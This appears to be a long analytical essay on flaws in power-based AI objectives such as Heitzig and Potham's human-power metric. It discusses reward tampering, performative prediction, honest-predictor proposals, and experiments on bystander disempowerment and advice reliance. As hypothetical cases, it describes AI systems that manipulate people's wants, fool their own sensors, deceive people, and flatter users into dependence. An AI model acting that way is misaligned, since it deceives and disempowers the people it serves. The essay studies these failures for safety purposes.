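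Time raises a similar problem. In the appendix's version for more general models, every possible continuation of events, up to any point, counts as a goal. Someone who lives through a long, fixed series of events that they can't influence therefore "attains" every stage of it with certainty. With ζ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives them up to 5.65 bits, about as much as a free choice among 50 outcomes. If the designers make the model record the same events twice as often and adjust the discount factor to match, this maximum rises to 6.64 bits. Elsewhere in the paper, Heitzig and Potham say that a person whose outcome is fixed has no power and should score zero.

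In a footnote to the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham had already warned that single-state goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". The appendix avoids a hand-written list of goals by adopting almost exactly what the footnote rejected. This moves the problem from the list of goals to the list of states, where it may be harder to spot, because people can read a goal list of moderate length but usually can't read a learned state space.

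Some results hold however finely the goals are divided. In the 2025 supplement, a robot divides money between two people, who use it to pay others to make choices in their favour. Specific goals require many such choices, while others require few. The robot splits the money equally whether specific goals count for less or for exponentially more, because any weighting affects both people in the same way. The measure is therefore fairly safe for comparing people with similar opportunities, but it can go wrong when comparing different kinds of opportunity, such as a meal and a bowl.

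### Teaching people to want less

Weights could solve the problem of the sixteen bowls. If designers give all the bowls of soup together the weight of one dish, offering more of them adds nothing to the score. Designers could also weight each goal by how likely people are to have it, which is Heitzig and Potham's fallback, but then the robot can also raise its score by changing what people want.

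Philosophers know the problem from debates about liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes one view on which liberty depends on how many doors are open to a person, and another on which it depends more on going through the right doors for the right reasons. Isaiah Berlin, who named the two views "negative" and "positive" liberty, first described negative liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He later withdrew that description because it implied that a slave could become free by learning to be content. On his revised view, a locked door makes people less free even if they don't want to go through it.

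Jon Elster made a related point about welfare in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If people's wants shrink to fit their circumstances, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the circumstances are good. Elster distinguished this from learning, in which someone tries both alternatives and comes to prefer one, and from deliberately training oneself to want something different. A formula that depends only on the resulting wants gives the same score whichever of these processes produced them.

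A person might want to go to the kitchen, which is open, or to the workshop, which is locked. The robot treats the two goals as equally likely, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, or −1 bit. The robot then persuades the person that workshops are dull, and the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The sum rises to 0.9, or −0.15 bits, though the workshop is still locked. Unlocking it would have raised the sum to 1, or 0 bits, so persuasion achieves 85% of that gain in bits. If the key is hard to find, a robot optimising for a high score soon may persuade the person instead of unlocking the workshop.

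Weighting by likelihood also changes what the metric measures. The weights add up to 1, so the sum can't exceed 1, or 0 bits, however many options a person has. Someone who wants only the kitchen and can get there scores 0 bits, the same as someone who can go to any of a thousand places. Having more options then helps only when the robot is uncertain about what a person wants. Once the robot has persuaded someone to want just one thing, other options add nothing to the score, so a contented slave can get the maximum.

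The robot has this incentive only if it expects its words to change the weights that it will later use. Designers could make it score every plan with the weights it holds today. The locked workshop would then keep its weight of 0.5 throughout the plan, so the robot would gain nothing by persuasion. But it would plan badly for people who are going to change. It would put little value on leaving room for a piano, for example, even if the person was about to take up the instrument. Updating the weights every morning would help, but any change of mind that the robot had caused by accident would then be included in the next day's weights.

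A fixed, unweighted goal set handles persuasion more simply, because the formula measures what would happen if the person wanted the workshop, whether or not they do. The sum is 1 for the kitchen plus 0 for the workshop, both before and after the conversation. Only unlocking the door raises it to 2, which adds one bit. On this point, the result of ignoring actual wants is consistent with Berlin's view. Once the door is open, the robot's score falls if the person forgets how to find the workshop after years of not wanting to go there, so the robot has some reason to help them keep that skill.

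The protection depends on the set of goals staying fixed. If designers derived it from language models, as Heitzig and Potham expect, and people stopped writing about a goal because they had given up on it, a list based on newer text might leave that goal out. Under one of the axioms, removing a goal that nobody can attain doesn't change the score. So the robot gains nothing from the omission at first, but it also no longer gains by making the goal attainable.

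Even a fixed set doesn't meet an objection that Philip Pettit raised against Berlin in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). Pettit pointed out that if adapting one's wants can't make a person free, neither can flattering whoever controls the door. Yet if a person learns to charm the guard, and the model predicts that the guard will always let them through, their capability for that goal becomes 1, just as it would if the door were unlocked.

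Without weights, Sen's objection also applies in full again. Suppose a person with 100 attainable goals could either see a dying sister once more or receive 20 new television channels, with the visit and each channel counted as separate goals. The visit would add 0.014 bits to the score, and the channels would add 0.26. Counting future power doesn't correct this ranking, because the visit may not lead to any other goal. If the visit had a hundred times the weight of a channel, because people care about it that much more, the robot would choose the visit. But whenever a visit was hard to arrange, the robot would then benefit if the person cared less about it.

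## Can the system shape the model that scores it?

Heitzig and Potham's robot computes human power from its own world model, so a change in the model can raise the score even when people gain no actual power. This is world-model shaping, which can happen in three ways. Training may preserve errors that happen to raise the score. The robot may alter the information that reaches its sensors. Or it may act on a prediction about people until they change to fit it.

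### Errors that survive because they are convenient

When Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", they single out the human behaviour model as the likeliest place for it.

That model has several adjustable parts. In the proposed version, a person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise deliberates, with some chance of choosing badly. Designers therefore have to estimate the person's habits, how often habit takes over, how reliably the person deliberates and what the person expects others to do.

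Suppose a canteen serves soup and salad, and a diner has taken the soup on each of 1,000 days. In one model, the diner chooses deliberately. They wanted soup every day and would have taken salad if they had wanted it, so they have two attainable goals, or 1 bit of power. In another model, the diner acts out of habit and would take the soup even on a day when they wanted salad, so they have one attainable goal, or 0 bits. Both models fit all 1,000 days, and another 1,000 days of soup wouldn't help to choose between them.

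Developers can end up with the convenient model unintentionally. If they train several versions that fit the data equally well and keep the one whose robot reports the most human power, they will keep the version with the deliberating diner. The same happens if a single training process adjusts the model and the planner together to raise the score. If the data leave ten such habits unresolved in unrelated parts of life, the highest and lowest scores among the models that fit differ by 10 bits.

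We could settle the question about the diner by paying them to take the salad once, but nobody could run such a test for every goal the metric counts.

In Heitzig and Potham's two-phase training, the designers freeze the human behaviour model before the robot starts learning. This stops the robot's training from adjusting the model directly, but developers can still compare finished systems and keep the one with the best score.

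Some convenient errors come from the design itself. In a version for situations where people see only part of what is going on, the 2025 supplement assumes that they remember everything they have observed and draw correct conclusions from it, though they can still choose badly. A robot that unlocks the workshop and flashes a notice on a screen as someone walks past would therefore get credit for telling them, even if they missed the notice or forgot it.

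### Three models of one person

The 2025 supplement also gives an example in which one description of a person leads to three different models. At each step, a person at a workbench can carry on or leave for good. They earn one point for each step they carry on and nothing once they leave, and they discount future points by a factor of 0.99. The robot can't do anything.

The person chooses by a soft rule with reliability β. The value of carrying on, Q, depends on how likely they are to carry on later, and that probability, p, depends in turn on Q:

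Q = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99p)

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βQ))

A model of this person is self-consistent if its value of p satisfies both equations. When β is 0.275, three values do: about 0.73, about 0.85 and a value so close to 1 that the person would leave about once in a trillion steps. Heitzig and Potham report about 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72, but these don't solve the equations as printed, which rule out any p below 0.57 at that β.

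To turn this into a score, the discount can stand for a bell that has a 1% chance of ringing after each step, with the goal of still being at the bench when it rings. If that is the person's only goal and ζ is 2, the three models give:

| Chance of carrying on at each step | Value of carrying on | Chance of reaching the goal | Computed power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.73 | 3.6 points | 2.6% | −10.5 bits |
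| 0.85 | 6.3 points | 5.4% | −8.4 bits |
| Almost 1 | 100 points | Almost 100% | 0 bits |

Every row has the same bench, the same options for the person and the same reliability setting. Only the choice of solution differs, and switching from the lowest solution to the highest adds 10.5 bits of computed power.

The choice of solution may depend on a detail of the software, such as its initial guess for p. A program that applies the equations repeatedly settles at 0.73 if it starts at 0.5, but stays at 1 if it starts there. Heitzig and Potham hoped to single out one solution by starting with β at zero and following the solution as β rises. Their supplement casts doubt on this method because the path can turn back on itself, which it does at a β of about 0.29 with the equations as printed.

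Watching the person at the bench would soon rule out some of these models, since even one early departure would be almost impossible under the highest solution. But if the person has never pursued a goal, there is no behaviour to check the models for that goal against.

Heitzig and Potham describe the low solution as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the person sees little point in carrying on because they expect to give up later. A good coach might change that expectation and raise the person's real chance from 2.6% to nearly 100%. But a robot that only swapped one model for another would record the same gain without the coaching.

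Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper avoids the problem by assuming that the world never returns to an earlier state, which lets the robot work backwards from the end to a single answer. It also takes the model of human behaviour as given, so the theory does not cover how that model is selected.

### Altering the inputs

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the delusion box, an imaginary device that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent choose what it observes. Of the four kinds of idealised agent they considered, the three that sought reward, a fixed goal or accurate predictions would use the box to give themselves the observations they wanted. The fourth, which sought new knowledge, would have no use for the box, because observations it had chosen itself would teach it nothing.

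A robot that learns from a power score could have a similar incentive. In the neural-network version that Heitzig and Potham sketch, the robot receives a score each time it reaches a new state, computed from a description of that state. The description is always correct in a simulated floor plan, but in a real building it would come from cameras. If the robot taped a photograph of an open workshop door over the lens, it could receive 0.58 bits even with the door shut.

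Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed this kind of tampering in 2021. They distinguished changes to the reward function from changes to its inputs, and proposed design principles against both. An agent should judge possible futures by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting that function. It should also be rewarded for what it believes about the state of the world rather than for what its sensors show.

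A robot that plans with a world model nearly meets the second principle. If its model represents the camera and the door separately, it predicts that the photograph will leave the door locked, so the score doesn't rise. This protection is weaker for facts about people's minds, because the robot can observe them only indirectly. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could estimate from observations how reliably a person chooses, and cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings.

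Suppose a person choosing between two options gets the one they want 75% of the time, which gives a power score of 0.17 bits. If a relaxed reading on the headset raises the model's estimate to 95%, the score rises to 0.85 bits. The robot could get that reading by making the decision clearer or by playing soothing music. Unless the model accounts for the fact that music affects the reading but not the choice, both actions get the same score.

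The robot can also make its evidence worse without falsifying anything. In Heitzig and Potham's diagram of the system, the robot's actions affect people, and observations of those people feed back into the models. A robot that always opens doors for people collects no data on whether they can open doors themselves, so a mistake about that ability could last indefinitely.

### Changing people to fit the prediction

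Suppose a robot cares for a woman recovering from a fall and predicts her chance of being able to walk to the shop. If the prediction is low, the robot brings a wheelchair, she stops practising and her chance falls to 2%. If the prediction is high, the robot arranges daily walks and her chance rises to 70%. A prediction of 2% or 70% would therefore prove correct, because the robot acts on whichever one it makes.

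Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the study of such cases performative prediction in 2020. A prediction is performatively stable if it still holds after people have responded to it. Several predictions can be stable, as they are here, and accuracy is a bad way to choose between them. The expected squared error is about 0.02 for the 2% forecast and 0.21 for the 70% forecast. If developers reward a predictor for accuracy after the event, it can therefore cut its expected error to about a tenth by making the 2% forecast, which puts the woman in the wheelchair.

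David Krueger and colleagues studied a related incentive in 2020. They used the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. In a simulated content-recommendation system, they found that adding an outer process that selects among learners could bring out an incentive to change the users. So developers can create this incentive by how they choose between versions, even if they train each version only to do well on its immediate task.

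A power objective favours the better outcome for the woman. With ζ at 2, her walk to the shop contributes 0.49 to the sum if her chance of getting there is 70%, and only 0.0004 if it is 2%. But the gain is real only if the robot's model of her recovery is right. If she wouldn't recover however much she walked, a forecast of 70% would still raise her computed power, and might lead to another fall.

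More data may not be enough to make such forecasts reliable. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies ranges of predicted outcomes that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, even after people have responded to the prediction. A number L limits how far outcomes can shift for a given shift in the prediction. If L is below 1, useful guarantees are possible, but the amount of data required grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.9 requires about 100 times as much data as no feedback. If L can be 1 or more, every method fails in at least one possible environment, either because its ranges contain the true outcome less often than they should or because they are too wide to be useful. When two different forecasts would each come true if made, switching from one to the other moves the outcome as far as the prediction, so L is at least 1. The guarantee therefore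 can't cover the woman's case.

### False beliefs that help people reach their goals

Heitzig and Potham illustrate their robot's incentive to mislead people about one another with a case of two fully rational people, each with a single goal. Both must decide whether to insist or give way, without knowing what the other will do. Each person's chance of success is:

| What they do | What the other person does | Chance of success |
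| --- | --- | --- |
| Insist | Insists | 1/6 |
| Give way | Insists | 1/3 |
| Insist | Gives way | 1 |
| Give way | Gives way | 3/4 |

Each person does best to give way if the other insists and to insist if the other gives way. So if both have correct beliefs, one insists and is certain to succeed, while the other gives way and has a one in three chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, their penalties add up to 1 + 9 = 10, which gives an aggregate power of −3.32 bits.

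The robot can instead make each of them believe that the other will insist. Both then give way, each has a 75% chance, and the penalty falls to about 3.56, which gives a score of −1.83 bits. The robot gains about 1.5 bits by deceiving both people.

The gain is real, because the two people together reach their goals more often. Heitzig and Potham say this might justify the deception. But one person's chance of success has fallen from 100% to 75% without their knowledge, and the formula gives true beliefs value only as a means to other goals. The deception would also be hard to maintain. If the two met again and each expected the other to give way as before, both would insist, and their chances would drop to one in six. An enforceable agreement would give both the same 75% chance without deception, but the example doesn't include one among the robot's options.

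Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. They call the penalty a Shannon divergence but don't specify its exact form or weight. One natural choice, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they don't overlap.

In this example, the robot only has to make each person think the other is more than 60% likely to insist, because that is enough to make them give way. A belief just above that level adds about 0.4 bits of divergence per person. Since the deception lowers the power penalty by about 6.4, the weight on divergence has to exceed about 8 per bit to deter it. Higher stakes require a larger weight. If giving way to someone who insists succeeded one time in 10, and two people who both insist each succeeded one time in 20,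 the weight would have to exceed about 74. If the divergence has an upper limit, any fixed weight on it would fail once the stakes were high enough.

The penalty would also give the robot a reason to tell people what it expects others to do, which Heitzig and Potham count as an advantage. But people may change their behaviour when they hear these forecasts, so this remedy for false beliefs brings back the problem of performative prediction.

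### Whose rationality, and which people?

Designers also have to decide which version of a person to model. Someone filling in a form with two options might pick the right one 75% of the time when tired, 95% when rested and always if they never made mistakes. These rates score 0.17, 0.85 and 1 bit. If the designers assume that people never make mistakes, this person already scores the full bit, so the robot gains nothing by improving the form or letting them rest.

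Modelling people as they are gives the robot a reason to help them, but it also rewards the robot for changing them. Sleep and a stimulant might both raise a person's accuracy to 95%. The robot would distinguish between them only if its model predicted that the stimulant would later reduce the person's power. The person might object to being drugged even if it didn't.

The 2025 design deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that people expect the worst of the robot, so designers could not simply require its model to match observed behaviour. An auditor who compared the model with real behaviour would find a mismatch that the designers intended, which could make an unintended one harder to spot.

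The measure also depends on what counts as part of the person. Suppose a man uses an AI assistant that fills in forms for him and gets them right 95% of the time. If it follows his wishes, counting its accuracy as his seems fair, as we would count what he can see with his glasses on. But if the assistant makes its own choices and he approves them without reading, he doesn't have that power. The metric can represent this difference because it depends on what would happen if he wanted something else. However, a model trained on his account records may not distinguish the two cases.

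Heitzig and Potham expect that deciding who counts as human will become a problem in very large settings. If the model fails to recognise someone as human, that person's penalty drops out of the total and measured aggregate power rises. The rise is largest when the person overlooked has the least power, because that person's penalty is the largest. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each and a third has none. The total penalty is ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, and aggregate power is −1 bit. If the model mistakes the third person for a machine, the penalty falls to 1 and aggregate power rises to 0.

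### Training the predictor to be honest

One reply is to separate prediction from the objective, so that the part of the system that models the world isn't rewarded for predictions that raise the system's score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed proposal of this kind, called Scientist AI. Its predictor estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. Separate software decides how to use these estimates, and a guardrail blocks any output whose predicted risk of harm is too high.

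The training data distinguish facts from claims. If the woman recovering from her fall says she can't walk to the shop, the data record that she said so, but not whether it's true. Bengio and colleagues intend this distinction to stop the predictor from imitating what people say. For the same reason, they wouldn't start from an existing large language model, whereas Heitzig and Potham expect to draw their goal sets from one.

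They also require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning developers never reward or select a predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. Developers therefore can't keep whichever version makes the robot report the most power. They also can't choose between saved versions by their accuracy after deployment, which would have favoured the wheelchair.

This removes the incentive to shape the world, but the feedback remains. Developers may train a new predictor on data that includes more recent observations. If robots have meanwhile put many patients in wheelchairs, the new predictor will learn from people who have lost the ability to walk.

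The paper's main safety theorem sets this limit:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set threshold. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, counted before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the theorem would give an uninformative upper bound of 100%.

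Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality on the condition that C is limited, but they don't prove that C and R are small. They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together, which very few predictors would make by chance. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards those predictors. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the outcome. They judge harm by the best estimate available from the data, so they can miss a danger that the data don't reveal.

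Honesty is also hard to train directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as one that reports the system's best guess and a truthful answer as one that is correct. It argues that rewarding truthful answers doesn't always produce an honest system. The problem is worse for a power metric, because trainers seldom know the correct answers to questions about goals that people don't have. Bengio and colleagues try to address this by requiring the predictor to reason through explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent with each other, but they acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem.

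### Counterfactual questions and answers given as ranges

For predictions that change what they predict, Heitzig and Potham suggest counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen if the answer had no effect. They cite the paper by Bengio and colleagues and another by Heitzig alone in support. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues against this approach, because anyone who acts on the answer is no longer in the situation the question describes. If the woman's chance would be 40% with no forecast, the counterfactual answer is 40%, which is wrong whether the robot brings a wheelchair or arranges walks.

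Bengio and colleagues have the predictor treat a published answer as an action whose effects it can forecast. If several answers would each come true once published, the surrounding software chooses between them by rules that people can audit. Heitzig wants to remove that choice, because any freedom to pick between self-fulfilling answers gives hidden goals a way to influence the world. He proposes that the system give a set of probabilities instead of one number.

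The answer is a set of probabilities, and it must contain exactly those the event could have when a reader adopts all or any part of the answer. Heitzig uses Knaster and Tarski's theorem about order-preserving maps to prove that a smallest such set always exists and is never empty. If the answer has no effect on the event, the set contains only the event's ordinary probability. If the definition is changed to include limiting values, a computer can approach the answer step by step, provided that small changes in the answer cause only small changes in the outcome.

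For simple questions, Heitzig restricts the answer to an interval. If higher forecasts always lead to better outcomes, the interval runs from the probability with no forecast to the stable value that repeated forecasting would reach. The woman's interval is 40% to 70%. It leaves out the 2% forecast, although that would also come true, so he offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, which here would run from 2% to 70%.

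These proofs assume a complete and correct model of how each possible answer would affect the outcome. In the woman's case, that model must include how the robot would use each forecast and how she would respond. Predicting her response again requires the human behaviour model, so the method removes the predictor's freedom to choose between answers but doesn't correct its mistakes about people.

The range also lets the planner choose which value to use. If walking to the shop is her only goal, 40% gives −2.6 bits and 70% gives −1.0. A robot that always uses the top of the range therefore gains 1.6 bits just by choosing the higher value. With the wider range, moving from the bottom to the top gains it 10.3 bits. Requiring it to use the lowest value would prevent this, but someone would have to build that rule into the planner.

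### Can a planner still exploit an honest model?

An honest predictor can still be wrong, and a planner that searches for high scores may find its mistakes. How serious this is depends on the kind of mistake. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans of varying quality and ordinary errors, the plan with the highest estimate gave people 5.7 bits on average, while its raw estimate would have been about 8.4. A predictor that correctly modelled the spread of plan quality and errors would estimate 5.7 instead. The selected plan would then do as well as estimated, on average, so a predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues aim for would remove a real part of the problem.

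The rest comes from the gap between that ideal and a real predictor. Limited computing power can make its answers differ from the best estimate the data allow, and that estimate can be wrong because of poor data or mistaken starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues show that with enough computation, the chance of encountering a question on which the predictor is confident without good reason becomes vanishingly small. But a planner doesn't encounter questions at random, and as with the rare faulty plans described earlier, a wide enough search will almost certainly find such an error.

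The argument that serious harm requires many errors to occur together is also weaker when a planner can search over many options. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the predictor mistakenly approves each step one time in 100. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are wrongly approved is one in 10²⁰. But if the planner can try 1,000 variants of each step and keep the best-scoring one, the chance of finding an error at every step is about 99.96%. The planner doesn't have to know which approvals are mistakes, because it selects for high scores and the mistaken approvals score well.

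This calculation overstates the danger if the predictor treats similar variants alike, and training that penalises inconsistent answers should encourage it to do so. But the theorem doesn't cover a robot that uses the predictor to plan how to raise human power. Bengio and colleagues exclude three things from their guarantees: honest mistakes from limited data or computing power, deliberately misleading questions, and the safety of agents built on the predictor, which would include this robot.

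## What happens to power the measure does not count?

A robot with an accurate model of the world can still take power away from people. A power metric counts only the power that certain people have, over a certain period, with certain machines there to help them, so losses outside those limits don't change the score. Researchers have produced a few such losses in experiments, though mostly in very small simulated worlds.

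### How working assistants estimate power

Channel capacity is too hard to calculate exactly in most realistic settings, so existing assistants rely on estimates. Du and colleagues' faster method simulates a person acting at random and measures the variance of the end states, or how widely they spread. A wide spread counts as high empowerment. They used this method in the block-moving and spacecraft experiments described earlier.

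Spread is different from choice, though. Someone who can end up in either of two rooms ten metres apart, equally often, has a variance of 25, while someone who can end up at any of five spots one metre apart along a workbench, equally often, has a variance of only 2 despite having more options. Someone whom a crowd pushes around has a high variance but no control over where they go.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) used contrastive learning, training neural networks to tell real pairs of actions and later states from mismatched pairs. The networks can do this well only if the actions carry information about what happens next. The robot tries to increase that information. The method beat earlier ones in simple simulated tasks and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

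It estimates a quantity called effective empowerment, which is the information in the actions a person actually takes, not the maximum that channel capacity uses. This makes it easier to learn, but options that people rarely use add almost nothing to the score. If the diner in the earlier example takes salad one day in 100 and soup on the others, their effective empowerment is about 0.08 bits. A robot that removed the salad would lower its score by about 0.08 bits, although it would have taken away one of the diner's two options.

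*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models that help programmers. These assistants often write a long block of code that starts out right and then goes wrong, and the programmer has to repair it. The paper's method, Empower, teaches an assistant when to stop. It cuts a human-written program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text was. It trains the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and each token (a word or part of a word) is 99% likely, the assistant learns to write 68 tokens and stop.

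The reasoning is that predictable code gives a programmer little control over where the program goes, so they lose little if the assistant writes it. They then reach the next real decision sooner. Ellis and colleagues tested the method in two ways:

- A language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer on a set of coding problems. An assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with the strongest alternative.
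- Eighteen people tried the assistant and a strong baseline. They preferred the new assistant 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. They also deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

This is better evidence of usefulness than any gridworld provides. But predictable code can still matter. Suppose 95% of programs that collect email addresses keep them indefinitely. An assistant trained this way would probably write the line that keeps them, and the programmer might never consider deleting the addresses after a month. The results also come from people working with an assistant, so they don't show what happens to people's ability to program alone.

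### When helping one person costs another

All three methods measure the power of the person the assistant serves. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, examined what happens to a bystander. In their simulation, a user and a bystander each walk towards a goal on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, while an assistant moves boxes or gets in the way. Each goal reappears elsewhere once it is reached.

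They trained one assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and another to help the user reach their current goal. Neither received any reward for what happened to the bystander. They then calculated:

bystander disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Each term sums the bystander's empowerment over the whole run, discounting later steps. A positive result means the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. The reference assistant acts at random. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability, and the table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

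| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the objectives is small enough to be due to chance in the first two rows, but the choice of objective clearly matters in the last two. An assistant trained on the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. With the empowerment objective, assistants with more abilities sometimes did less harm, perhaps because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without blocking anyone.

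The empowerment objective still caused some odd harms. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, it arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it.

These figures depend on the choice of reference, which is an assistant acting at random. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the trained assistant never moves the box. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering them, even though they would have been just as trapped with no assistant. The definition also counts any loss, however small. The percentages show that the problem arises easily in these grids, but they are weak evidence of how common or serious it would be in an office.

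The low figure of 27% may depend partly on a modelling error. When the assistant estimates the user's empowerment, it assumes that the bystander moves at random. Yang and colleagues think the assistant has little reason to freeze the bystander because its estimate already allows for the bystander's movements. A more accurate model of the bystander could give it a reason to do so.

Their estimator is also rough. It varies only a person's next action and then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps. Suppose someone in a long corridor can step left or right. Three deliberate steps can take them to any of four places, which gives a channel capacity of 2 bits, but the estimator gives 0.31 bits. The estimate is also the same whether the assistant intends to block a doorway indefinitely or might wander off.

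### Does counting everyone solve the problem?

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 further layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no obvious rule for choosing the weights.

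Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that penalises inequality, so their aggregate can fall even when the sum rises. If the user goes from 3 bits to 5 and the bystander falls from 2 to 1, the sum rises from 5 to 6. With the inequality parameter at 1, the aggregate falls from 1.42 to 0.91, so their robot would have a reason to avoid the change. Counting everyone this way deals with much of the bystander problem, provided that the model includes the bystander and predicts their behaviour well.

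The measure still leaves out power that people have only as a group. Suppose three neighbours have four possible goals each. Each neighbour can reach three of the goals alone, but the fourth, moving a piano, takes all three people. When the robot calculates one neighbour's power, it averages the others' behaviour over all the goals they might have. If each of the other two helps only when moving the piano is also their own goal, the chance that both will help is 1 in 16. With ζ = 2, a robot that made the piano impossible to move would reduce each neighbour's power by about 0.002 bits, even though the group would have lost one of its four goals.

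The loss would be larger if the model predicted that neighbours help when someone asks. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that a metric could also count the power of groups to reach shared goals, but they don't develop the idea. Such a metric would be hard to compute in full, since even 30 people can form more than a billion groups. Heitzig and Potham also leave for future work the question of how much one person can affect another's power, which matters when one is the other's landlord or employer.

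A loss of power can also come so late that discounting makes it count for little. Suppose a person could keep 2 bits of power forever, or have 3 bits for a while and then none ever again. With the robot's discount factor at 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the second plan scores higher if the good period lasts at least 194 steps. If a step is a day, that is about six and a half months. With a discount factor closer to 1, the good period would have to be longer, but no value below 1 removes the problem.

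### An adviser that people are free to ignore

When a system can only talk, nothing happens unless a person acts on what it says, which seems to avoid most of these harms. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that people can gradually lose the freedom to reject its advice. For example, someone who asks for driving directions finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, they follow every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

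In the model, a person follows the advice with some probability, which stands for their reliance on it, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes after each message:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, for example through flattery, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman measures a person's power by the best result they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. In the simplest case, a person left alone would always choose a task worth 1 per round, but the adviser pushes a worthless one. If the person follows 30% of the advice, the most they can guarantee is 0.7 per round.

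Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee, for any goal, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. An adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less by sometimes recommending what the person was going to do anyway, so it can do at least as much harm.

The adviser's objective in this model is approval, not power for its own sake, and the model assumes that people who rely on an adviser rate the same answer more highly. In one example, a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, flattering in the first round of a 15-round session gains 0.097 over the 14 later rounds, which is less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session the gain is 0.102, so flattery increases total approval. If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't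 fade, the adviser does best by flattering for 64 rounds and then stopping. By then the person relies on it 47% of the time, and the guarantee has fallen from 1 to 0.53.

The disempowerment index compares what the person could have attained at the start, with no adviser, with what they can expect now. It judges both by the person's original goals and splits the difference into three parts:

disempowerment = loss because the world has changed + loss of the guarantee through reliance − credit for an adviser that helps

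These parts explain why common safeguards only partly work. Checking each message before deployment misses the growth in reliance, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. A fixed cap on reliance limits the second loss but not the first. If following a piece of bad advice once would do permanent damage, an adviser that gave it every round would have about a 92% chance of causing that damage within 50 rounds, even with reliance capped at 5%. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the reason to flatter, as in the 15-round session, but it doesn't reverse any damage.

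In this deliberately simple model, people either obey the advice or ignore it, and nobody uses it to form a better plan of their own. Their goals and their ability to manage without help stay fixed. Oberman notes that real skills fade with disuse, which would add a loss that neither caps nor resets prevent. The figure of 15 rounds is specific to this example, but the result that a longer relationship can change an adviser's best strategy applies more generally.

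### Ratings in real conversations

The assumption about approval matters a great deal because developers often use people's ratings to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, provide some evidence on it in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used automated, privacy-preserving methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values.

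Severe cases were rare. Distorted beliefs were the most common risk, at roughly one conversation in 1,300, followed by distorted value judgements at one in 2,100 and distorted actions at one in 6,000. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, and rose over the period studied. At a rate of one in 1,300, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such cases daily.

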